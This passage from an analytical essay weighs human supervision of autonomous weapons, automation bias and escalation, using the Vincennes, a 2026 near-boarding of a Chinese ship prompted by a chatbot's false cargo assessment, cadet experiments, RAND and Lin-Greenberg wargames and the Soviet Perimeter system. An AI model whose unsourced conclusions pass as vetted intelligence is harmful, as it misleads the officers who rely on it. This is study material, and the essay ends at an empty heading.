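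Petrov, whom many have in mind when they call for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, was monitoring a system that could only give a warning. When he doubted the warning, he could prevent a launch by keeping it to himself. An officer on the loop, supervising a system that fires unless someone stops it, would have had to act on the same doubts by halting his own country's response in what might have been the first minutes of a nuclear attack. That takes much more confidence than withholding a warning. If humans had been out of the loop, Petrov's doubts would have made no difference.

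### What the Vincennes's system showed

Kahn and colleagues use the 1988 shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as their example of algorithm aversion. In their brief account, the cruiser's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output in favour of their own mistaken judgement.

The altitude readings that Ding describes make the case less clear, because the crew had to compare them itself. The system could therefore hold data that pointed to an airliner without showing that conclusion on a screen. A crew shows algorithm aversion when it sees the right answer and dismisses it. The confusion over altitude looks more like a crew misreading numbers in a hurry, whatever it made of the system's other data. Teaching the crew to trust the computer would not be enough to fix that, because the problem lies in the display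 and the crew's arithmetic.

The case also does not prove that the airliner would have survived with the crew out of the loop. An automatic mode would have held fire only if its firing rules gave weight to the data indicating a civilian flight. Under a cruder rule, such as the destroyer captain's morning order, the system might have fired anyway.

### The Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

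*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to help rewrite this conclusion in the usual format of an official intelligence report and circulated it within the military. Aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

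An anonymous source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". This is one person's judgement, and CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the source of the intelligence about the manifest, responded to CNN's requests for comment. US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately respond either, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story published in The Straits Times.

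Chinese state media retold the story the next day. *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), in 环球时报 (Global Times), quoted no Chinese official. It reported that some social media users thought the US military was blaming AI for its own failings, since it had made grave intelligence errors without AI, including the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

That objection has some merit. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and much harder to see what it is based on.

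Keating says the incident appears to be a textbook case of automation bias. That may be right, but it depends on whether the analyst had evidence that should have cast doubt on the chatbot's answer, and the published accounts do not settle this. The officers who received the report saw a familiar format, so even an officer who would have questioned a chatbot's answer had no obvious reason to question this one. People cannot guard against trusting a machine too much if they do not know they are relying on one. Schuler adds that, according to CNN, the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-produced information.

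The incident shows the value of a slow operation, because preparing to board a ship gave officials a chance to look again. Nobody has explained publicly what prompted them to do so. If the same false label had gone to an automatic weapon, its supervisor would have had only the intervention window to ask where the label came from. The incident does not compare supervised with unsupervised weapons, since the chatbot was a decision-support system and humans made every decision to act.

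### The West Point experiment

Single incidents cannot show how often people trust machines too much, so Kahn and colleagues tried to measure it. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public who had taken the same test in 2022 as part of a larger survey in nine countries. To match the cadets, they included only members of the public aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

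Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could be sure of the answer.

In most rounds, the participant gave a first answer, received advice and then gave a final answer. The advice varied in three ways, making eight conditions: it came from an AI or a human analyst, the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or was still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong. In a ninth condition, the participant received no advice and could not change the answer.

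| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer, according to the text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed their answer, according to the summary statistics | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
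| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The paper gives two sets of switching rates without reconciling them, but in both, the cadets changed their answers roughly 60 per cent as often as the public. The clearest result is that when the AI was wrong in an easier round, about one in 12 cadets gave up a right answer to follow it, compared with more than one in six members of the public. Those figures allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores and experience of AI.

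Cadets also switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it had not (4.6 per cent). The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group, so the results may reflect deference to advice in general as much as deference to machines.

Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-judged trust, which it probably would be in real life. In the experiment, however, the researchers varied the accuracy of the advice separately from the description of the adviser, so the cadets were responding to a label unrelated to the advice's accuracy. A false assurance of quality might therefore mislead them more than it would the public, much as the standard format of the report on the Chinese ship misled the officers who read it.

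The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret. If the AI's advice was right in about half of the cadets' 516 easier rounds with advice, the 229 "rejections" make up nearly nine in ten of the rounds with right advice. But cadets got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right, so in many of these cases they had probably agreed with the AI from the start and had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The figures are therefore weak evidence that algorithm aversion is common, or that it is equally common in both groups.

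The experiment's results are consistent with military training working, but the two groups differed in other ways. The public group did little better than chance in practice, and people who are mostly guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment deals with part of this problem. The cadets also took the test three years later, when AI tools were more familiar, and 72 per cent of them were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public group. Once the researchers had allowed for the other differences, experience of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Something about the cadets protected them, but the study cannot show whether it was their training, the kind of person who enters West Point or something else.

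### An experiment modelled on Petrov's position

A smaller experiment, run for an undergraduate thesis, put 113 people in a position more like Petrov's. Each participant read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they saw 25 early-warning indicators and had a minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

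One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw risk assessments that they believed came from an AI, although the researcher had written them in advance. One of these two groups saw reasonable assessments in all four early crises, while the other saw a badly wrong one in one of those crises, which gave a high risk when the indicators showed a low one.

In the fifth crisis, the indicators again suggested little danger, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a preemptive strike. Of the participants who had seen the AI make four good predictions and no errors, 31.4 per cent launched a nuclear attack. Among those who had seen it fail once, 9.1 per cent did, almost the same as the 8.8 per cent in the group without an AI. Seeing only good predictions made people more than three times as likely to launch an attack that the indicators did not support.

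The groups were small. The percentages fit groups of 35, 44 and 34 people, of whom 11, four and three would have launched. Most participants reported no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human, so some of the effect may come from respect for any confident adviser. People might take more care with real weapons than in a survey, but real operators may have years of good experience with a system, which could build far more trust than four rounds.

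Both experiments tested people who received advice and then made a decision themselves, rather than people watching a weapon that would fire unless stopped. This matters because a supervisor's typical failure is an error of omission, which means not stepping in when they should, and Kahn and colleagues could measure only errors of commission. Their participants had to give a final answer in every round that included advice, whereas a supervisor may watch for hours with nothing to do and must then notice that something is wrong.

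The percentages therefore do not apply to supervisors, but some of the reasons behind them probably do. A run of successes can make people less inclined to check the machine, whether they have to approve a shot or can allow it by doing nothing. Practice with failures should help in both roles, as long as the failures resemble those of the real system. Participants in both experiments also had evidence on the screen that could show the advice was wrong. A supervisor who sees only the machine's conclusion cannot check it this way, however sceptical they are.

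### Is supervision at machine speed an illusion?

Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, argue that people will keep only the appearance of control in intense, AI-driven warfare. They compare military decision-makers to Lucy and Ethel in an episode of the comedy *I Love Lucy*, who have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, the two women stuff chocolates into their mouths and clothes. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

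They argue that more sensors and unmanned weapons will produce a backlog of decisions that people can't handle. Officers will then improvise to clear it. They may approve recommendations in batches without looking at each one, accept whatever the machine suggests, or change its settings without permission so that it handles more decisions by itself. In each case, officials could still claim that a human was in the loop, when in practice the human was at best on the loop.

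The human's formal role matters when a system makes decisions faster than an officer can review them. Suppose it produces 90 firing decisions an hour and the officer needs a minute to review each, so the officer can review only 60. If the officer is in the loop and must approve every shot, the other 30 wait, and the officer loses control only by starting to approve shots without reading them. If the officer is on the loop, and shots proceed unless the officer stops them, the other 30 go ahead unreviewed even if the officer works perfectly. Overload then leaves the officer out of the loop for a third of the shots, although no one has broken a rule.

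The evidence that officers behave like this is weaker than the argument that they would. Hill and Gerras quote an Israeli intelligence officer who used Lavender, a program that identified people in Gaza as possible bombing targets. He said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the weak checking resulted from a policy that commanders could have changed, and it does not prove that people cannot keep up.

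In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) agrees that putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, but she does not conclude that human judgement is futile. Armed forces can train, test and regulate their users more strictly than most employers can. Sometimes the right rule is to leave the machine alone. For example, US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because correcting the flight computer makes a crash more likely, though they still have to watch the launch closely.

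The experiments give her some support. West Point cadets had 10 seconds or less to look at each aircraft and usually kept a right answer when the AI was wrong. In the Petrov-style study, after a single failure in training, rash launches fell back to the level of people without an AI. Short decision times do not by themselves make people approve whatever the AI recommends. But the cadets judged only ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes, and they were not under fire or facing a growing queue. Hill and Gerras are concerned with hours of decisions under fire, which neither study tried to reproduce.

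Training can improve each review and perhaps shorten it, but only up to a point. If practice cut the officer's review from 60 seconds to 50, the officer could review 72 shots an hour instead of 60, and 18 would still go ahead unexamined. To cover those, a commander would have to add a second officer, slow the system down, or let it fire without review only at targets that are very hard to mistake for anything else, such as missiles already diving at the ship. A second officer helps only if the two divide the work, because if both watch the same screen, each may assume the other is checking.

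## How the cost of miscalculation depends on who decides and who is exposed

Even a careful supervisor will fail to stop some mistaken shots. If a mistaken shot destroys a drone, the government that owned it can more easily choose not to respond than if the shot kills a crew. How serious a miscalculation is therefore depends on who is exposed as well as on who decides to shoot. Sending machines instead of people may tempt leaders to take risks they would otherwise avoid, even though it sounds safer.

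### The cost leaders expect and the cost they pay

The actual cost of a miscalculation is all the harm it causes, including any retaliation and its consequences. The expected cost is the harm leaders think a miscalculation would cause, weighted by how likely they think it is. Leaders have to act on the expected cost because they learn the actual cost only afterwards.

Suppose a government wants to fly patrols near a rival's coast and puts the chance of losing an aircraft at 1 per cent per flight. It rates the loss of a crewed plane at 100 and the loss of a drone at 5, so the expected loss is 1 for each crewed flight and 0.05 for each drone flight. A government willing to accept an expected loss of 1 could replace one crewed plane with 20 drones, or with a single drone sent so close to the coast that the chance of losing it rises to 20 per cent. Either choice brings the expected loss back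 to 1. If a shootdown can also start a wider fight, which these values leave out, the government ends up worse off than before.

This problem is usually called moral hazard, which means taking greater risks because one does not personally bear the consequences. The Forge applies the idea both to governments that send drones and to those that attack them. In June 2019 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. According to an outside assessment by the Soufan Center, a research organisation, Iranian commanders had apparently judged that destroying an aircraft with nobody aboard would change little. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike but called it off less than an hour before it was due. American forces carried out cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries instead. If that assessment is right, the Iranian commanders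 came close to a serious miscalculation.

The harm done by one side's faulty weapon depends mainly on what the other side has sent within its range. If the other navy in the strait replaces its patrol plane with a drone, a missile fired at it by mistake from the destroyer kills nobody. Replacing the destroyer with an unmanned ship would not protect the patrol plane's crew.

### RAND's wargame

In 2020 RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, in which Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues reported a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia. China played against the United States and its allies, including Japan and South Korea, and both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the game move by move in an article.

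China let AI make many battlefield decisions, but people still crewed much of its fleet because the country had been slow to modernise. The United States and Japan mostly left decisions to people and put machines at the front. Players could also change how much autonomy their systems had, and some did so to signal resolve.

The game began when China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States replied with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI decision-support system. The attack achieved little because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend much on the system.

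Next, the United States and Japan held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set the missile defences on their warships to run fully autonomously. China watched the exercise but took no action.

China then tried a limited blockade of Japan. On the advice of its AI, it sent one destroyer to close one port. The American players could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China moved on to unrestricted submarine warfare, using AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port, and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.

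The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. The two allies then decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game.

China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets around the islands. Missile defences stopped some of the missiles, but the fleets suffered damage and casualties. They withdrew beyond the range of China's missiles, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

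#### What drove the escalation

The autonomous missile defences around the Senkakus come closest in this story to a weapon with humans out of the loop, and they provoked no response. The conflict grew at other points. The one-ship blockade confused the Americans because a machine had chosen it for reasons they could not work out. This is a problem with decision support, and it would have arisen even if a Chinese admiral had approved the order.

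The attacks on unmanned ships and aircraft show that an action's consequences can differ greatly from those expected. Chinese players could regard these attacks as low-risk because they killed nobody, but the attacks drew in the forces that sank the submarine. The side that kept humans in charge of its decisions caused the first deaths and, as far as the story shows, did so on purpose.

RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation puts more weight on two other causes: players could not understand how the machines behaved, and they felt little reluctance to attack uncrewed targets. Neither cause depends on speed. The recommendation of a one-ship blockade, for example, would have been just as baffling if the machine had taken a week to make it. Faster supervision would have helped with escalation caused by speed but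 done little about the other two causes.

### Four combinations of decision and presence

Wong and colleagues sorted forces according to whether mainly humans or mainly machines make the decisions, and whether mainly humans or mainly machines are present on the battlefield. This gives four combinations:

- humans decide and machines are present
- humans decide and humans are present
- machines decide and machines are present
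- machines decide and humans are present

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation reports RAND's ratings for two arrangements. When humans decide and machines are present, escalation is less likely and the cost of miscalculation is lower, because people can intervene before an action goes ahead and losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. The American and Japanese forces in RAND's game mostly fitted this description. When machines decide and humans are present, escalation becomes extremely likely and the cost of miscalculation is higher, because nobody can intervene and the losses include lives. China was roughly in this position in the game.

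In the two middle combinations, either humans both decide and are exposed, or machines fill both roles. Errors may be rarer with humans in both roles, but they are more likely to kill. The two combinations cannot be ranked by logic alone, because the ranking depends on how much rarer the errors are and how much more harm they do.

A supervisor on the loop does not fit neatly into either category of this scheme. The foundation describes human decision-making as having humans in the loop and machine decision-making as leaving no room for intervention, so the ratings cover only the two ends of the scale. Elsewhere in its article, the foundation discusses on-the-loop supervision of air defences that can run by themselves. It thinks the risk of escalation is relatively low if a human on the loop can step in, but warns that this may not hold for offensive weapons. Such direct comparisons are otherwise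 scarce, though this one is a judgement that was not tested in the game.

#### The price of caution

According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the less escalatory arrangement left the United States and Japan in a passive position, while China decided when the conflict would escalate. A government that reads this result may conclude that it should delegate more to machines, even if it accepts that delegation makes escalation more likely.

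RAND also found that crewed systems may deter better than unmanned ones. An opponent who knows that nobody will go to war over a drone has less reason not to attack it. However, replacing crewed forces with unmanned ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to defend an ally.

It is hard to say how much of China's advantage came from its machines. The scenario made China the challenger, and a challenger usually moves first. The American and Japanese players may also have been cautious by temperament. They lost control of events partly because they tolerated several attacks before responding, which they could have done with any mix of humans and machines.

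#### What one game can support

Wong and colleagues ran one game and did not have a second group of players face the same crisis with different equipment. Other players might have ignored the blockade or struck back on the first day. RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends wargaming more scenarios.

The larger difficulty is that the two sides differed both in who made decisions and in whether their forces were crewed. Machines made the decisions on China's side and its ships had crews, while its opponents had human decision-makers and unmanned forces. If China's side of the conflict was more dangerous, the game cannot show whether machine decisions or human presence made it so. Separating the two effects would require at least one more game in which only one of these factors changed.

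### What happens when the lost aircraft has no crew

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran experiments that varied only who was exposed. He expected governments to retaliate less for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft, a pattern he calls remote-controlled restraint. One reason is that leaders see less need to weaken an enemy who has destroyed only equipment, and less danger of looking weak if they hold back. Another is that losing a machine provokes less anger, and angry people accept more risk.

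To test this, Lin-Greenberg ran seven wargames with 28 people who had military experience, about half of them in air defence or drone operations (*Wargame of Drones*, 2022). He randomly assigned them to teams of three to five. Each team played an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander on how to respond.

In the scenario, two invented neighbours, Katunia and the American ally Dakastan, have a territorial dispute. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. The scenario differed between teams only in the aircraft, which was a Predator drone for four teams and a crewed MC-12 for the other three, with all four people aboard the MC-12 killed.

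| | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed aircraft (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Proposed only non-violent responses, such as diplomacy or a show of force | 4 | 0 |
| Planned to send forces to recover bodies or wreckage | 1, "if easy" | 2 |

Luck is an unlikely explanation for the result, even with only seven teams. If the type of aircraft made no difference, and three of the seven teams were always going to propose strikes, random assignment would put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. This does not show how large the difference would be among other officers or in another crisis.

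The teams' discussions help explain the result. People who had lost a drone joked about it, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. One team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." People who had lost a crew were more willing to take risks, and some treated recovering the bodies as a duty. But both groups spent most of their time on how to prevent further attacks and protect America's reputation, and anger was not the main theme in either. Even the teams that chose strikes tried to limit them. One picked a single missile site and planned to hit it from friendly airspace.

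Teams that had lost a drone still feared that Katunia would take advantage if they did nothing. One team moved its flights away from the border, another put forces in the region on higher alert, and a third planned fighter escorts for its drones and threatened to use force the next time. A government might tolerate losing one drone but fight after losing several. Lin-Greenberg accepts that tolerance has this limit and thinks countries with few drones would reach it sooner.

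#### The survey of officers

In the wargames, the crewed aircraft differed from the drone in two ways: it had people aboard, and they died. Lin-Greenberg separated these differences in a survey of 158 American military officers. Some read about a lost drone, and others about a lost crewed aircraft whose pilot died, was captured or was rescued. They then chose a response from a five-step scale: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site.

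On average, the officers chose milder responses to the loss of the drone than to the loss of the crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. An attack that endangers people therefore seems to provoke a stronger response, whether or not anyone dies. This matters for mistakes because it is often a matter of luck whether a missile fired in error kills anyone.

#### Do real governments behave this way?

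Russia's conduct in 2015 fits the pattern. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Moscow denied having lost an aircraft. In November, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and a pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, sent warships to the Mediterranean and announced sanctions. The comparison is imperfect because the jet was Russia's second loss in two months, and its leaders might have been less patient by then. It does illustrate another advantage of drones. A government can pretend it hasn't lost one, which is much harder to do when a pilot has been killed or captured.

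The Forge cites the Global Hawk incident to show that Iran was tempted into a dangerous act because it expected the consequences to be minor. Lin-Greenberg cites the same incident to show restraint, since Trump answered with a cyberattack and said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard. Both can be right, because Iran's decision to shoot and America's decision to hold back were separate. The drone cost about $130 million, more than seven times the price of an MC-12, so the absence of a crew probably mattered more to Trump than the money did.

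The experiments leave some questions open. All the players and officers were American, and military planners do not have to win elections. Nobody played Katunia, so the teams did not see how it would react to their responses. As far as the players knew, the attack was deliberate. A government that believed the attack was an honest mistake might respond more mildly to either kind of loss.

Because the drone was remotely piloted, Lin-Greenberg could change who was exposed while keeping the same kind of decision-maker. His results therefore isolate the effect of exposure, which RAND's game could not separate from the effect of who decides. They suggest that human presence raises the pressure to retaliate, but they cannot show what a supervisor's veto adds.

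### Cheap losses and more frequent incidents

If governments rarely retaliate when their drones are attacked, rivals have less reason to avoid shooting at them. Lin-Greenberg found some evidence of this in another wargame, but argues that the muted response still helps control escalation. In his earlier dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) combined experiments with studies of American drone flights in the Cold War and Israeli ones since the 1960s. He similarly concluded that drones will make military confrontations more frequent, but that few of these will escalate.

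Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), however, argue that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons makes it politically easier to start a war. They expect more low-intensity conflicts between well-matched rivals, any of which might grow into a larger one.

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, gives this worry some support with a mathematical model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chance of victory, lowering the economic cost of fighting or raising its political benefits, though none of these effects is guaranteed. The same project also found that robotic technology made no significant difference to Russian public support for a military intervention. This is evidence against the idea that leaders will win public support for wars more easily once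 machines do the fighting, at least in the one scenario tested.

A confrontation can start with machines and come to endanger people. In February 2018 an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace. Israel shot it down and attacked the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that attack, and Israel responded by striking air defences and other military positions near Damascus. The exchange ended after Russia intervened. According to The Forge, it is highly unlikely that Iran would have risked a crewed aircraft on such a flight, and moral hazard was to blame for what followed.

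The details fit Lin-Greenberg's account better than this suggests. Israel started the next round in response to the intrusion, so the exchange did not grow through Iranian retaliation for the drone. The fighting widened further after a crewed jet was lost. RAND's wargame escalated similarly, from unmanned losses to the loss of a crewed submarine and then an attack on the fleets. In both cases, the early unmanned losses brought people into range.

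Losing some machines can also be serious for reasons unrelated to crews. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary by Burgess Laird, describes a hypothetical campaign to expel an invading army in which NATO uses autonomous swarms against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. Some of those defences and networks also serve Russia's nuclear forces, so the attack could create the fear of being disarmed that Posen described in the 1980s. If a swarm mistakenly destroyed an unattended early-warning radar, it might cause more alarm than the sinking of a patrol boat, even if nobody died.

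### Combining errors, retaliation and frequency

Some invented numbers show how these effects combine. Suppose a machine fires by mistake and nobody stops it in 2 per cent of encounters between rival forces with a supervisor on the loop, and in 5 per cent with humans out of the loop. Suppose also that retaliation follows 20 per cent of the shots that destroy a machine and 60 per cent of those that kill people. Multiplying the two chances gives the risk that an encounter leads to retaliation.

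| Human role | What the mistaken shot hits | Uncaught error | Retaliation after an error | Risk per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the loop | A machine | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| On the loop | People | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |
| Out of the loop | A machine | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Out of the loop | People | 5% | 60% | 3% |

The risk is lowest when a human supervises the weapon and the targets are unmanned. Removing the supervisor multiplies the risk by 2.5, and making the targets crewed multiplies it by three. An unsupervised weapon that faces only drones is therefore slightly less dangerous than a supervised one that faces crewed aircraft.

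If encounters became four times as common because losing a drone is less serious than losing a crewed aircraft, there would be 4,000 encounters with drones instead of 1,000 with crewed aircraft.

| Human role | Retaliations from 1,000 encounters with crewed forces | Retaliations from 4,000 encounters with unmanned forces |
|---|---|---|
| On the loop | 12 | 16 |
| Out of the loop | 30 | 40 |

Unmanned forces were safer per encounter, but they now produce more retaliation in total, with or without a supervisor. Retaliation for a lost machine is one-third as likely, so unmanned forces produce more of it once encounters become more than three times as common. A supervisor on the loop still cuts the number of retaliations by 60 per cent, whether the exposed target is manned or unmanned.

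Retaliations also differ in how much harm they do. If the typical response to a lost drone is a cyberattack, and the typical response to a dead crew is an airstrike that does ten times as much harm, the supervised weapons cause 16 units of harm in encounters with drones and 120 in encounters with crewed aircraft. On that measure, the unmanned forces are much safer again. The comparison then depends on how often a minor response leads to a major one, as happened over Syria in 2018. Repeated losses could also make unmanned forces less safe, since a government that kept losing drones would probably become more than 20 per cent likely to retaliate.

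The supervisor's advantage rests on two assumptions. The first is that the victim's government reacts the same way whether or not somebody could have stopped the shot. It might be angrier at a crew that watched the mistake happen without stopping it. When a drone is lost, retaliation would have to be 2.5 times as likely after a supervised error as after an unsupervised one (50 per cent compared with 20 per cent) to cancel out the benefit of supervision. None of these experiments measured that difference.

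The second assumption is that supervision leaves the number of encounters unchanged. Leaders who believe that a supervisor will catch most errors may send armed machines closer to a rival's forces, or send them more often, as they may with drones. If they accept two and a half times as many encounters because they trust the supervisor, they face as much retaliation as they would have with unsupervised machines kept further away.

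## Giving up human control as a threat

A government could take its own people out of the loop on purpose and make sure its rival knows, because a rival who believes that nobody can stop a machine has good reason not to set it off. The theory and nearly all the evidence for this idea come from nuclear strategy.

### The game of chicken

In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, both die. Strategists use the game to model confrontations between nuclear powers, in which each government wants the other to give way and neither wants a war. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is government A's result and the second is government B's.

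| | B backs down | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A backs down | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| A stands firm | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

Each government does best by standing firm if the other backs down, and backing down if it doesn't. With these values, a government should stand firm only if it thinks the other is less than 10 per cent likely to do the same.

Suppose A says it will go to war unless B backs down. B may not believe this, because if B stands firm, A will have to choose between backing down, which loses it 10, and war, which loses it 100. A driver in a game of chicken can remove such doubts by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. If A can make it similarly impossible for itself to back down, B faces the choice between losing 10 and losing 100, and gives way. Strategists call this tying hands, which means making a threat more believable by making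 it harder not to carry out.

A public promise commits a leader only weakly, since the leader can break it and accept the embarrassment. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that giving control to a machine could commit a leader much more firmly. A computer will carry out a suicidal order just as it would any other, unless its programmers tell it otherwise.

A threat can also work without being certain to be carried out. The economist Thomas Schelling, who developed much of this theory in the 1960s, imagined two mountain climbers roped together. Neither can believably threaten to jump, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where either might slip. Raising a shared risk like this is called brinkmanship. In the example, B loses 10 by backing down. Standing firm gains it 10 if A gives in and loses it 100 if war breaks out, so B does better by backing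 down once the chance of war is above about 18 per cent.

Schelling also described a "little black box" that would start a war automatically under conditions known to both sides. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) explains that the box is appealing because an enemy has less reason to test a threat the more automatic it is. But the box would also start a war if those conditions came about by mistake or if hackers fed it false data. Leaders in a crisis tend to overestimate their control over events, so they may underestimate this danger when they switch the box on.

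Johnson also points to research on revenge, which people may want even when it gains them nothing. An enemy planning a nuclear attack may therefore expect the survivors to retaliate even without a machine. If so, automation adds the most credibility to threats that people would have little desire to carry out.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, better known in the West as Dead Hand, had some features of Schelling's box. Its designers wanted to be sure of retaliating even if an American attack killed the country's leaders. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), this was a test of Perimeter. The first missile relayed a launch order by radio to the second, which then fired from its silo without any action by a local crew.

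Western writers pieced together how the system worked mainly from interviews with people who had designed or operated it. Their accounts differ in places, but the sequence was roughly this:

1. In a crisis, the Soviet high command switched the system on. Blair says that it did so by sending part of the missiles' unlocking codes to a special radio station.
2. Sensors looked for the ground shocks, radiation and changes in air pressure that a nuclear explosion causes, as Thompson (2009) describes in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*.
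3. If they detected an explosion on Soviet soil, the system checked its link to the General Staff, the top of the military command. If the link worked and no further signs of attack followed, the system shut down. HF Underground's *Dead Hand System* puts the wait at between 15 minutes and an hour.
4. If the link was dead, launch authority passed to a few officers on duty in a deep bunker.
5. The officers launched command rockets, which flew over the missile fields for about half an hour and radioed the nuclear missiles to fire.

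The officers in the bunker were in the loop, but the crews at the missile sites were not, because the missiles would launch on the rockets' signal whatever the crews did. Blair gives the bunker team a smaller role than other writers do, describing its work as "mechanical procedures" in an otherwise automatic system, but even on his account someone had to carry out those procedures.

It is hard to say how much protection the officers offered. They would have been working from a checklist, cut off from their commanders and surrounded by evidence that their country had been destroyed. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet veteran who had worked on the system, told Thompson he did not know whether he would have pushed the button if he had been in the bunker.

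Soviet planners also drew up a version with nobody in the bunker but decided it was too risky, according to Daily Kos (2009). A blog is weak evidence for a claim about secret Soviet planning, but the claim fits the other accounts, which describe a system that still needed people.

Perimeter was a poor threat because the Soviet Union kept it secret. Thompson noted in a KPBS interview (2009) that the American government, by contrast, told Moscow it had nuclear bombers in the air around the clock. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) recalls the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet doomsday machine fails to deter an attack because it was kept secret.

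Yarynich's explanation makes sense of the secrecy. In a passage of Thompson's article that WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* reproduces, he says the designers wanted to restrain their own side. A Soviet leader who received an unclear warning of attack might have felt pressure to launch before it was too late. With Perimeter switched on, that leader could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. Only Soviet leaders had to know about the system for it to work this way. Perimeter is therefore better evidence that automation can let a government wait than that it can frighten a rival.

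The United States prepared for the same emergency by relying on more people. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation themselves if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

### The case for an American version

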